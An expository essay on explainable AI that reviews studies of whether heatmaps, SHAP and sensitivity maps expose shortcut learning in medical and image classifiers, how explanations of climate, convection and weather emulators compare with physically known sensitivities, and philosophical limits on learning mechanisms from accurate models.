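The second swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. In another test, the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images. This raised the log-odds by 6.57.

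The heatmaps marked lungs and letters in the same way and, as Oh and Jin point out, did not show which was genuine and which was spurious. The researchers could tell them apart because they knew where the images had come from and what radiologists examine. Without that knowledge, someone might have treated the highlighted letter as a minor oddity in a model that also used the lungs. The diaphragm and heart would have been even easier to excuse, since they are part of the patient's anatomy.

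The highlighted lungs may well have reflected real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, and it made the lungs cloudier and altered the markers, so networks can learn the real signs. But a map that highlights both lungs and marker doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from each. The researchers concluded that only a minority came from real signs of COVID-19, partly because some shortcuts, such as recognising a patient's sex, also work at new hospitals.

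Kauffmann and colleagues later found a similar problem in a classifier built on PubMedCLIP, an existing model trained on radiology images and their captions. They combined the same online collection of COVID-19 images, which included some negative images, with negative images from the American hospital. The classifier's accuracy averaged 88.6% across the two diagnoses. It correctly classified every test image from the American hospital but misclassified 10 of the 25 negative images from the online collection as positive. An explanation of why PubMedCLIP treated pairs of positive images as similar highlighted the text written on them.

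### Planting shortcuts on purpose

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect the data before they looked at any heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when the user has no such suspicion, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added an artificial shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds.

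They then checked whether each model relied on the shortcut. They took images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and counted how often the prediction changed to the class with the shortcut. They labeled the model a shortcut model if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

For heatmaps, they measured visual similarity on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are some of the scores for bone age with the hospital tag:

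| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged image, compared with a map of only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut and normal models' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, compared with a map of only the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can reveal a visible shortcut when the user looks at an image that contains it. The last row shows that heatmaps also highlight the tag for models that don't use it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model relies on it. The blurred background was difficult to detect even for someone who knew about it.

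The middle row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut. This is plausible, because a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag. But the low scores for the first two methods mean that their maps did differ between the models. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ.

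The researchers also tested TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept the user defines with example images. For bone age, they used six regions of the hand and wrist that radiologists examine. TCAV revealed the shortcut when they also defined the tag as a concept, but when they used only the clinical concepts, the shortcut model's scores did not differ significantly from the normal model's. A radiologist who checked whether each model used the right bones could therefore have been equally satisfied with both.

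The remaining method finds the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a tagged test image, it tended to retrieve other tagged images when applied to a shortcut model. These all belong to the same class, which is normally a sign of a good explanation, so the shortcut could increase a user's confidence.

In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

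| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who saw concept scores and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the shortcut model. Heatmaps made people somewhat more doubtful, but they only lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral.

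In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues challenged the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that the similarity measures were hard to interpret. In one of their tests with simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known shortcut, compared with 1.0 for ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images in their own setting, so the problem may be more serious for some images than for others.

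Cardozo and colleagues instead trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones for each planted shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on explanations from the rest. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time on one dataset of simple shapes and 72% to 83% of the time on another. On the first dataset, it was almost as accurate on images that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to unaffected classes, where people could see nothing wrong.

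This shows that heatmaps contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of models with the same shortcut. Someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for can't create those examples, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would find an unexpected shortcut.

### How explanations have found shortcuts

Explanations have nevertheless uncovered shortcuts that nobody had planted or suspected. Researchers often name models that rely on such shortcuts after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its audience's reactions. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues describe several such models in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides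 it among the input pixels.

In one study, two image classifiers both recognised horses well. The heatmaps for a neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for an older type of classifier highlighted the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed in the dataset of 9,963 images. Removing the tag weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

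This discovery met the conditions Adebayo and colleagues later identified. The tag was visible, and the researchers looked at images containing it and explained the prediction it supported. The tag's distance from the horse also helped. If the photographer had put a watermark across the animal, the heatmap might have looked sensible.

In the chemistry example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, the researchers noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. They expected an atom's neighbours to affect its score, so they investigated and found that the network wasn't fully combining the information about atoms and their bonds. This was a design fault rather than a shortcut, but they found it because the explanation contradicted a specific expectation they had.

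*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) used data in which people had marked the true anomalies pixel by pixel. Comparing these marks with heatmaps showed that every detector studied sometimes relied on the wrong features.

Kauffmann and colleagues extended the search to general-purpose image models, which learn without labels for a particular task. They found that CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet, matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers added the logo to every picture. Removing the internal features that responded most to text restored the accuracy to 85.0%. In this case, the researchers used an explanation to find a real fault and fix it.

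These successes are only weak evidence that explanations usually reveal shortcuts, because researchers can publish only the shortcuts they find. It is easy to miss one, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did at first with the same neural network whose heatmaps had correctly highlighted the horse and rider. They inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes in their dataset by eye and noticed nothing unusual about aeroplanes. They then developed a program that groups similar heatmaps across the whole dataset, and it revealed that the network was partly recognising aeroplanes by the plain blue borders added to make the pictures square. Filling these borders differently strongly affected the predictions.

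## How do explanations compare with physics when the equations are known?

In some parts of physics, researchers know the equations that produced the data. They can calculate what an explanation should look like and score the real one against it, so nobody has to judge whether it looks reasonable. Lapuschkin and colleagues couldn't do this because they had no correct heatmap of an aeroplane to compare with the ones they inspected. The invented binding rules for molecules also made scoring possible, but equations give the size and direction of each effect as well.

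### An artificial climate

Mamalakis and colleagues built a test of this kind from artificial climate data. They generated one million maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. Every value was a departure from the normal temperature for the season, and the values at different points were correlated in the same way as in real observations. The researchers then invented a climate variable that depends on the whole map:

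$$F(x_1,\dots,x_{458})=\sum_{i=1}^{458} C_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the temperature departure at point $i$, and $C_i$ is a response curve made of six straight segments with different slopes. Every curve passes through zero, so an ocean at its normal temperature gives an output of zero. Because $F$ is a plain sum, the true contribution of point $i$ is exactly $C_i(x_i)$.

A neural network trained on 900,000 of the maps accounted for slightly over 99% of the variation in the other 100,000. The researchers explained its predictions for those 100,000 maps with several methods and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the true contributions:

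| Method | How it scores each point | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per small change in temperature | About 0 |
| Smooth gradient | Average gradient over noisy copies of the map | About 0 |
| Input × gradient | Gradient multiplied by the temperature departure | About 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient from the baseline, multiplied by the distance from it | About 0.8 |
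| Occlusion | Change in output when the departure is set to zero | About 0.8 |
| LRP, basic rule | Share of the output passed back through the layers | About 0.8 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | The same, but using only positive signals | Lower, even ignoring signs |

The gradient scored so badly because it measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributes to the output. If the output rises by 2 for each degree of warming at some point, and the water there is one degree colder than normal, the gradient is +2 but the contribution is −2. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who confuses them will get the sign wrong about half the time.

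A more serious problem with the positive-only rule is that it gives every point the same sign as the prediction. In one example, it showed the whole Atlantic raising the output when the Atlantic was lowering it. The rule still tended to highlight points that mattered, so a climate scientist who checked only whether the map highlighted the right oceans could easily have accepted it.

Even the best methods reached only 0.8, although the network's predictions were almost perfect. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that a perfect match isn't possible because the network is only a close approximation of $F$. They also fitted a linear model, which accounted for 65% of the variation, and its input × gradient maps had an average correlation of about 0.55 with the truth. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, input × gradient gives the model's contributions exactly, so the whole shortfall came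 from what the model had learned. Some of the neural network's shortfall may have the same cause, because neighbouring points have similar temperatures and a network could attribute one point's effect to another and still predict well.

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, object to treating such answers as the truth about a network, because the formula describes how the data arose and a trained network may not use the same features in the same way. They add that explanation methods rest on different mathematical ideas, so each would need its own correct answer. I think the first objection is right for testing an explanation method. It matters less for finding out whether the model has learned the physics, because then a mismatch is informative whether the model or the method is at fault.

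### Four explanations of one prediction

The correct answer also depends on the baseline. In a linear model $y=\sum_i w_i x_i$, input $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i-b_i)$ relative to a baseline $b$. The obvious answer, $w_i x_i$, assumes a baseline of zero.

Suppose the model is $y=2A+B$, with $A=10$ and $B=15$. Against a baseline of zero, $A$ contributes 20 and $B$ contributes 15. If the baseline is instead $A=9$ and $B=5$, then $A$ contributes 2 and $B$ contributes 10. The most important input changes from $A$ to $B$, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

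Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how this affects a real explanation. They used 80 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100 that differed only through natural variability. Their network took one simulation's map of average temperature for a year and predicted that year's global average across all 80 simulations. It therefore had to pick out the effect of outside influences such as greenhouse gases and ignore natural variability. Its typical error was about 0.07°C.

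For the 2022 map from one simulation, the network predicted 15.4°C. The researchers explained this prediction with four baselines:

| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Amount to explain | Where most of the credit went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Most areas between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Mostly land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
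| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean and North Pacific |

Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. An analyst who saw this agreement might not have realised that both maps would change completely with another baseline.

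The researchers interpreted each map physically. With the zero baseline, for example, the tropics and subtropics get credit because they store heat, which is why the Earth isn't at 0°C. With the 1850–1880 baseline, the high latitudes get almost no credit, although they warmed a great deal. The researchers suggest that temperatures there vary too much naturally to be a reliable guide to global warming. This is plausible, but it would have been just as easy to explain why the Arctic got a lot of credit.

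One result is more informative. In the simulated 2025, the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a natural cycle of warming and cooling, produced a strong pattern in the tropical Pacific. The explanation with the 2025 baseline gave this region little credit, as expected if the network has learned to ignore natural swings. If the network had learned to count such swings as global warming, the region would probably have received more credit.

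Input × gradient and the usual forms of LRP use a fixed baseline of zero rather than one the user chooses. Zero means average conditions if the analyst has subtracted the average from the data, but in raw data it may be a state that never occurs.

### Three equations with an exact answer

In the artificial climate, each point acts independently of the others, which is rarely true of weather. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a system whose variables affect one another. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a simplified model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below:

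$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\beta z$$

With $\sigma=10$, $\rho=28$ and $\beta=8/3$, the state $(x,y,z)$ loops around one of two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and occasionally crosses to the other. A small change in the starting state usually makes little difference to a short forecast if the state starts on a lobe, but between the lobes it can determine which lobe the state goes to next.

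Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the system's state 0.25 time units ahead from its current state. On test data, its $R^2$ was 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then calculated the correct sensitivities from the equations, without using the network. If the starting state changes by a tiny amount $(\delta x,\delta y,\delta z)$, the change evolves as

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d\,\delta x}{dt}&=\sigma(\delta y-\delta x)\\
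\frac{d\,\delta y}{dt}&=(\rho-z)\,\delta x-\delta y-x\,\delta z\\
\frac{d\,\delta z}{dt}&=y\,\delta x+x\,\delta y-\beta\,\delta z
\end{aligned}$$

Running these equations for 0.25 time units, starting with a change in $x$ alone, shows how all three outputs respond to $x$. Repeating this for $y$ and $z$ gives a table of nine sensitivities, where $M_{oi}$ is the sensitivity of output $o$ to input $i$.

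Bommer and colleagues had objected that different methods need different correct answers. Higgs and colleagues therefore made three, by putting the physical sensitivities into the formulas that the explanation methods apply to a network's gradients. Write $s$ for the starting state and $b$ for the baseline:

| Family | Methods tested | Physical reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient (saliency) | $M_{oi}(s)$ |
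| Attribution with a built-in baseline | Input × gradient and three LRP rules | $s_i\,M_{oi}(s)$ |
| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients and SHAP | $(s_i-b_i)\int_0^1 M_{oi}\bigl(b+\alpha(s-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$ |

The methods in each family scored highest against their own reference. The positive-only LRP rule again differed from the other two rules. Its correlation with input × gradient was 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the others.

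The size of the gap between the right and wrong references depended heavily on the score:

| Score | Against the matching reference | Against the wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of effects with the correct sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation between the sizes of the effects | 0.86–0.99 (without positive-only LRP) | 0.19–0.33 |

Guessing signs at random would score 0.5. An explanation can get roughly seven signs in ten right even if it measures something different from the reference, because all three references start from the same sensitivities and share many signs. The sizes of their values differ far more, so matching signs alone is weak evidence.

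### Good forecasts from wrong sensitivities

Higgs and colleagues next found that the explanations departed most from the physics on the stable lobes, where the emulator forecast best. The departures were smaller between the lobes, where forecasting is hardest.

This happens because a wrong sensitivity adds little forecast error in a stable region. Suppose that moving the starting state by one unit should move the forecast by 0.1, but the emulator moves it by 0.1 in the wrong direction. If the emulator is exactly right for one state, its forecast for a state one unit away is off by only 0.2. In an unstable region where the forecast should move by 5, moving it by 5 in the wrong direction would cause an error of 10. Training minimises the squared error, so it penalises the second mistake 2,500 times as heavily as the first. On the lobes, many wrong sensitivities give forecasts almost as accurate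 as the right ones do, so training does little to favour the right ones.

Part of this mismatch comes from the emulator, not the explanation method. A saliency map is the emulator's own gradient, so if it differs from the physical sensitivity, the emulator has learned the wrong sensitivity. The explanations matched the physics less well where the forecasts were more accurate, so an analyst who used forecast accuracy to decide which explanations to trust would have been misled.

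Part of the improvement in unstable regions may come from how departure from the reference was measured. Higgs and colleagues measured how unevenly the system stretches small changes in different directions. In six of the seven methods, the departure from the matching reference fell as this unevenness rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The emulator's forecast error rose with the unevenness, but the correlation was only 0.23. The measure of departure compares the overall pattern of the nine effects but not their total size, so where one direction dominates, a network can score well by getting that direction right.

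Higgs and colleagues call the Lorenz system a best case. It has only three variables, and the sensitivities come from exact equations. A weather model has millions of variables, and its equations only approximate the atmosphere. Nobody has tested whether explanations of operational weather models are also worst where the forecasts are best.

### Four accurate models of the same fluid

The Lorenz equations drastically simplify convection in a two-dimensional layer of fluid. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks on a full simulation of such a layer, with temperature and velocity on a grid of 128 by 64 points. They trained four kinds of network on the same 50 simulations and tested them on another 20.

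The correct sensitivities came from an adjoint model, which works backwards from one quantity in a forecast and calculates how much it depends on every variable at an earlier time. A saliency map is the same calculation applied to a network. The adjoint came from the same equations and simulation software as the training data, so only the networks' learning could explain a large mismatch with the saliency maps.

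All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. The researchers then asked how the average temperature of one small region, 20 steps ahead, depended on the earlier state of the fluid:

| Network | Rank for forecast accuracy | Similarity to the correct pattern (1 is perfect) | Relative error of the sensitivities (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | About 0.8 | About 0.6 |
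| Swin Transformer | 2 | About 0.3 | Close to 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | About 0.5 | About 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | About 0.3 | Close to 2 |

A blank map, with zero sensitivity everywhere, would have a relative error of exactly 1. Three of the four networks had a higher average error than that. The network with the second-best forecasts matched the physics no better than the one with the worst forecasts.

In the example that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the correct map showed a continuous band upstream of the target region, along the edge of a plume that later flowed into it. The Swin Transformer's map had scattered patches of both signs and almost nothing along much of that path. AFNO's map showed roughly the right area but was noisy and slightly out of place. Someone without the adjoint might have mistaken AFNO's map for a blurry version of the correct one.

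The researchers also changed the starting states by larger amounts and ran the networks again. Each network responded much as expected from its own sensitivities, so the explanations were faithful to the networks, which had themselves learned the wrong dependencies. The networks' responses to the changes were also wrong, which would matter to a forecaster estimating how uncertainty about today's conditions affects tomorrow's forecast.

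Chen and colleagues then studied CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño up to 20 months ahead. No matching adjoint exists for it, so they offered three kinds of indirect evidence that its sensitivities are physically meaningful. The patterns were statistically robust across 11 El Niño events, they correctly predicted how the network would respond to larger changes, and they matched what climate scientists know about how El Niño develops. For instance, the forecast depended on westerly winds over the tropical Pacific and on cooling in the tropical Atlantic.

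The second kind of evidence shows that an explanation is faithful to the model, but not whether the model has learned the physics. In the convection results, all four networks passed the same check, including the ones with badly wrong sensitivities. Statistical robustness does not show that a model has learned the physics either, because a network can make the same mistake in every event. So the case that CTEFNet has learned the physics rests mainly on agreement with domain knowledge. Chen and colleagues accept this, and describe the result as consistent with established dynamics rather than as direct validation.

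### Two verdicts on weather models

Researchers have made similar comparisons with models that forecast the weather of the whole planet, and have reached different conclusions.

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, studied SFNO, a neural network that forecast the 2010 European cyclone Xynthia well. They calculated how the energy of the winds over the Bay of Biscay depended on the weather 36 hours earlier, and compared the resulting maps with those from the adjoint of a physics-based model.

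The maps looked very similar. In both, the winds depended strongly on a narrow band of moisture stretching from the Azores towards Portugal, and on an S-shaped pattern of winds west of the Portuguese coast. A network that had not learned how the storm develops would be unlikely to reproduce such specific details. When the researchers adjusted the starting weather based on the sensitivities, the storm became stronger or weaker, much as in the physics-based model. The same adjustments made 20 degrees further west had little or no effect on the storm.

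The comparison also revealed problems with SFNO. Its forecast depended on conditions high in the atmosphere in a way that no known physical principle supports. It also relied so heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of pressure levels, that this reliance partly masked the influence of other variables. The researchers saw the same reliance for two typhoons. Changing the starting weather also altered the storm's surface pressure less in SFNO than in the physics-based model.

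*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024), by researchers at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, gives a less favourable assessment of the sensitivities of two other models: GraphCast, a neural network, and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components. Data assimilation combines observations with a forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, and it often relies on an adjoint.

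In a further comparison published in 2026, the same three researchers checked the sensitivities of two learned models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM, against a conventional physics-based model. Higgs and colleagues reported that the sensitivities were numerically exact, so they correctly described the learned models, but were physically implausible. Weather generally moves with the wind, so a forecast for one place should depend on conditions upstream. GraphCast's sensitivities lacked this upstream structure, and a spurious sensitivity remained at the original location. GraphCast also overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten. NeuralGCM's sensitivities were noisy from one level of the atmosphere to the next.

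These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams tested different models against different references and looked for different things. Baño-Medina and colleagues made a "purely qualitative" comparison, judging the shapes of the patterns by eye for a single storm. That storm was also in SFNO's training data, although it made up only 0.01% of the samples. Tian and colleagues' criticisms of GraphCast concern size as well as location. A network could produce a convincing band of moisture in the right place and still exaggerate its effect. The four convection networks also show that accurate models can differ greatly in how well they learn the physics, so a good result for SFNO is little evidence about GraphCast.

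Chen and colleagues criticise both comparisons because the physics-based and learned models differ in their variables, resolution and starting data, so a mismatch might come from those differences. In the Xynthia study, for example, the researchers had to compare the network's sensitivity to relative humidity with the physical model's sensitivity to specific humidity. These differences are a fair reason to discount small mismatches, but it's harder to see how they would account for a missing upstream pattern or a tenfold error.

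GraphCast's sensitivities can still help improve its forecasts. Higgs and colleagues describe work by Vonich and Hakim, who used them to adjust the estimated starting state of the atmosphere and cut ten-day forecast errors by 86%. Higgs and colleagues take this as a sign that such adjustments can expose errors in the estimates. Some adjustments may instead compensate for faults in GraphCast. One could test this by giving the adjusted starting states to a physics-based model and seeing whether its forecasts also improve.

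## Does a faithful explanation of an accurate model show how the world works?

In most fields, nobody can calculate the correct explanation from equations. Scientists can still check that a model predicts well and that the explanation is faithful to it, but passing both checks does not guarantee that the explanation describes the phenomenon. The four fluid networks forecast well and had faithful sensitivity maps, but most of them had learned the wrong dependencies. Better networks might have learned the right ones, but Oh and Jin argue that no improvement in accuracy or faithfulness would be enough by itself to show how the phenomenon works.

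### What the two checks leave out

We check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check tests whether the model shares the phenomenon's causal or mechanistic structure, so two models that differ only in that respect will get the same results on both.

Oh and Jin discuss three cases, starting with the COVID-19 networks that relied on letters in the corners of X-rays. That shortcut was fairly easy to catch because it stopped working at other hospitals.

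A shortcut that works everywhere is much harder to catch. A potential example is how radiographers position patients. Some of this depends on the direction of the X-ray beam, but the rest had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both of the datasets that DeGrave and colleagues studied. Suppose that every available hospital positions sick patients one way and healthy patients another. One model uses only the lungs and another uses only the position, and both give a risk from 0 to 100. If half the patients are sick, the baseline is 50, and SHAP (filling in missing features from all patients) gives:

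| Patient | Lung model: risk | Lung model: SHAP values | Position model: risk | Position model: SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, positioned as usual for the sick | 90 | Lungs +40, position 0 | 90 | Lungs 0, position +40 |
| Healthy, positioned as usual for the healthy | 10 | Lungs −40, position 0 | 10 | Lungs 0, position −40 |
| Sick, positioned like a healthy patient | 90 | Lungs +40, position 0 | 10 | Lungs 0, position −40 |

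Every patient in the available data belongs in one of the top two rows, where the models make identical predictions. An accuracy test uses only predictions and outcomes, so it can't distinguish the models. Testing at another hospital helps only if some patients there have other combinations of position and disease.

Researchers could collect any number of X-rays from the available hospitals without finding a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. One such patient would be enough to tell the models apart, because their predictions would differ by 80 points. To get this evidence, researchers would have to edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without changing the position, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either approach requires knowledge about the disease or the ward that they can't get from the model or its explanation.

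The SHAP values do differ between the two models, though, so a faithful explanation can reveal something that accuracy tests miss. A doctor who saw all the credit assigned to position would reject that model. This doesn't refute Oh and Jin, because the doctor supplies the knowledge that position isn't a sign of lung disease. But it does suggest that comparing explanations with domain knowledge is most useful when the field already knows which features matter. If the unexpected feature were a little-studied protein, the same +40 could be a discovery or an artefact.

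### A perfect predictor

Even a model that uses no spurious features and matches the phenomenon for every possible input could arrive at its answers by a different process. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, philosopher Emily Sullivan describes two programs for calculating factorials. Both give 5,040 for 7 factorial, but one keeps a running product, while the other first breaks the problem into smaller factorials and multiplies at the end.

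If nature works like one of these programs, a scientist who has that program and a faithful account of its steps will form a true belief about nature, while a scientist with the other program will form a false one. Both have a perfect predictor and a faithful explanation, so their evidence is equally good. Oh and Jin conclude that the first scientist's belief is true only by luck and therefore isn't knowledge.

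This case is less of a problem for SHAP than for methods that describe a model's internal steps. SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs, so they would be the same for both programs. A network that matched the fluid simulation for every starting state would also have the right sensitivities. A perfect predictor therefore captures how the outcome varies with the inputs, but it doesn't show the mechanism in between or whether the inputs are causes at all. A barometer reading, for example, may predict storms very well without causing them.

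Oh and Jin accept that building the right structure into the model can close the gap, but the structure then comes from the model's designer, as it did when Kumar constrained the effect of shaking. A constraint also leaves open any details finer than those it specifies. For instance, designers can require a network to diagnose patients through the state of their lungs without controlling how it recognises a diseased lung.

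### Many models for the same data

Two models with exactly the same predictions are a contrived example, but models that are almost equally accurate are common. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In the X-hacking experiments, the search for accurate models with different SHAP rankings relied on this effect. A faithful explanation describes only one of these models and does not show whether an equally accurate model would have a different explanation.

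McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that the problem begins before anyone trains a model. Scientists usually measure proxies rather than the causes they care about, and different mechanisms can produce exactly the same proxy data. A question about the mechanism is "identified" if its answer is the same for every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions.

If a question is not identified, more data of the same kind won't help answer it. Suppose the answer is yes under one mechanism and no under another, but both produce the same data. Any method that uses only those data returns yes with the same probability $p$ under both mechanisms. It is wrong with probability $p$ if the true answer is no, and with probability at least $1-p$ if the true answer is yes. One of these probabilities must be at least a half, so in the worst case the method does no better than tossing a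 coin.

McCormick's historical example is the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells, damp and stagnant water predicted outbreaks, and sanitary reforms based on the theory often improved health. A model trained on nineteenth-century records could have been accurate, and a faithful explanation of it could have ranked smell among the most important predictors. Many doctors at the time would have recognised this as domain knowledge. To determine whether bad air or germs caused disease, researchers needed different evidence, such as comparisons of water sources during cholera outbreaks and experiments with microbes.

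McCormick also simulated Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow seeds with plants that had wrinkled green ones, and the offspring were all round and yellow. When he crossed these hybrids with one another, the next generation had four types of seed in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rule explains this through factors inherited from both parents. But two weighted coin flips that don't depend on the parents, each giving the more common trait three quarters of the time, produce the same ratio. If someone crosses a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coin flips still give 9:3:3:1.

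McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on 6,000 simulated offspring of the hybrids, changing only the random elements of training. The networks predicted the probabilities of the four types for a cross between a round yellow and a wrinkled green plant. Among the networks with near-best accuracy, the four probabilities differed from the average prediction by a total of 0.095. When McCormick added data from other kinds of cross and labelled each one, the difference fell to 0.029.

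Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because the added data included the cross the question was about. More agreement between networks also doesn't prove they are right. If all 60 had predicted 9:3:3:1 for the new cross, they would have agreed perfectly, but each would have been wrong by a total of 0.625 if Mendel's rule is true.

### What could a scientist claim?

Sullivan distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which identify something that could cause a phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which identify what does cause it. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board became segregated, which showed that even a mild preference for similar neighbours could segregate a city. Researchers needed evidence about why real people move to show that such preferences had segregated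 any actual city, and they found only limited evidence, many years later.

Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and argues that this limits what scientists can learn from a neural network more than its opacity does. Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is fairly low.
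- Deep Patient predicts future illnesses from medical records. It was surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors often test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
- The third network predicts whether people identify as gay or straight from photographs on dating websites. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But it also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

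According to Sullivan, a scientist can use any of these models to say what might be going on, but needs independent evidence to say what is actually going on. Oh and Jin are slightly stricter, arguing that even a claim about what might be going on needs some outside support, because a scientist can't tell from a faithful explanation alone which parts reflect the phenomenon and which reflect accidents of the training data.

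Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. Jensen considers them phenomenological models, which are grounded in observations but leave the causal mechanism unknown. This seems a fair objection to the comparison with Schelling, who started with a mechanism but lacked data, whereas the developers of Deep Patient had plenty of data but no mechanism. On Jensen's account, the developers can claim to have found a relationship that needs explaining.

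Sullivan also argues that a model doesn't have to resemble the world to be informative about it. *Do ML models represent their targets?* gives the example of a photograph with its colours inverted. A viewer who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions about a person's appearance as they could from an ordinary photograph. Scientists may not know how to translate facts about a neural network into facts about the world, and even a perfectly faithful SHAP plot doesn't include that translation.

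People who only want to use a model's predictions need much less. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable. Oh explains that Durán's evidence for reliability includes how developers designed and maintained the algorithm, how experts assess it, and whether scientific communities have accepted it. A doctor could then be justified in believing a diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it. Oh and Jin agree about predictions, but not about claims of mechanism.

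The position model is a difficult case for this view because its diagnoses are reliable for as long as hospitals keep positioning patients in the same way, and a doctor may have no warning that one hospital has changed its practice. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes that even advocates of computational reliabilism recommend caution before concluding that high accuracy justifies belief in a model's outputs.

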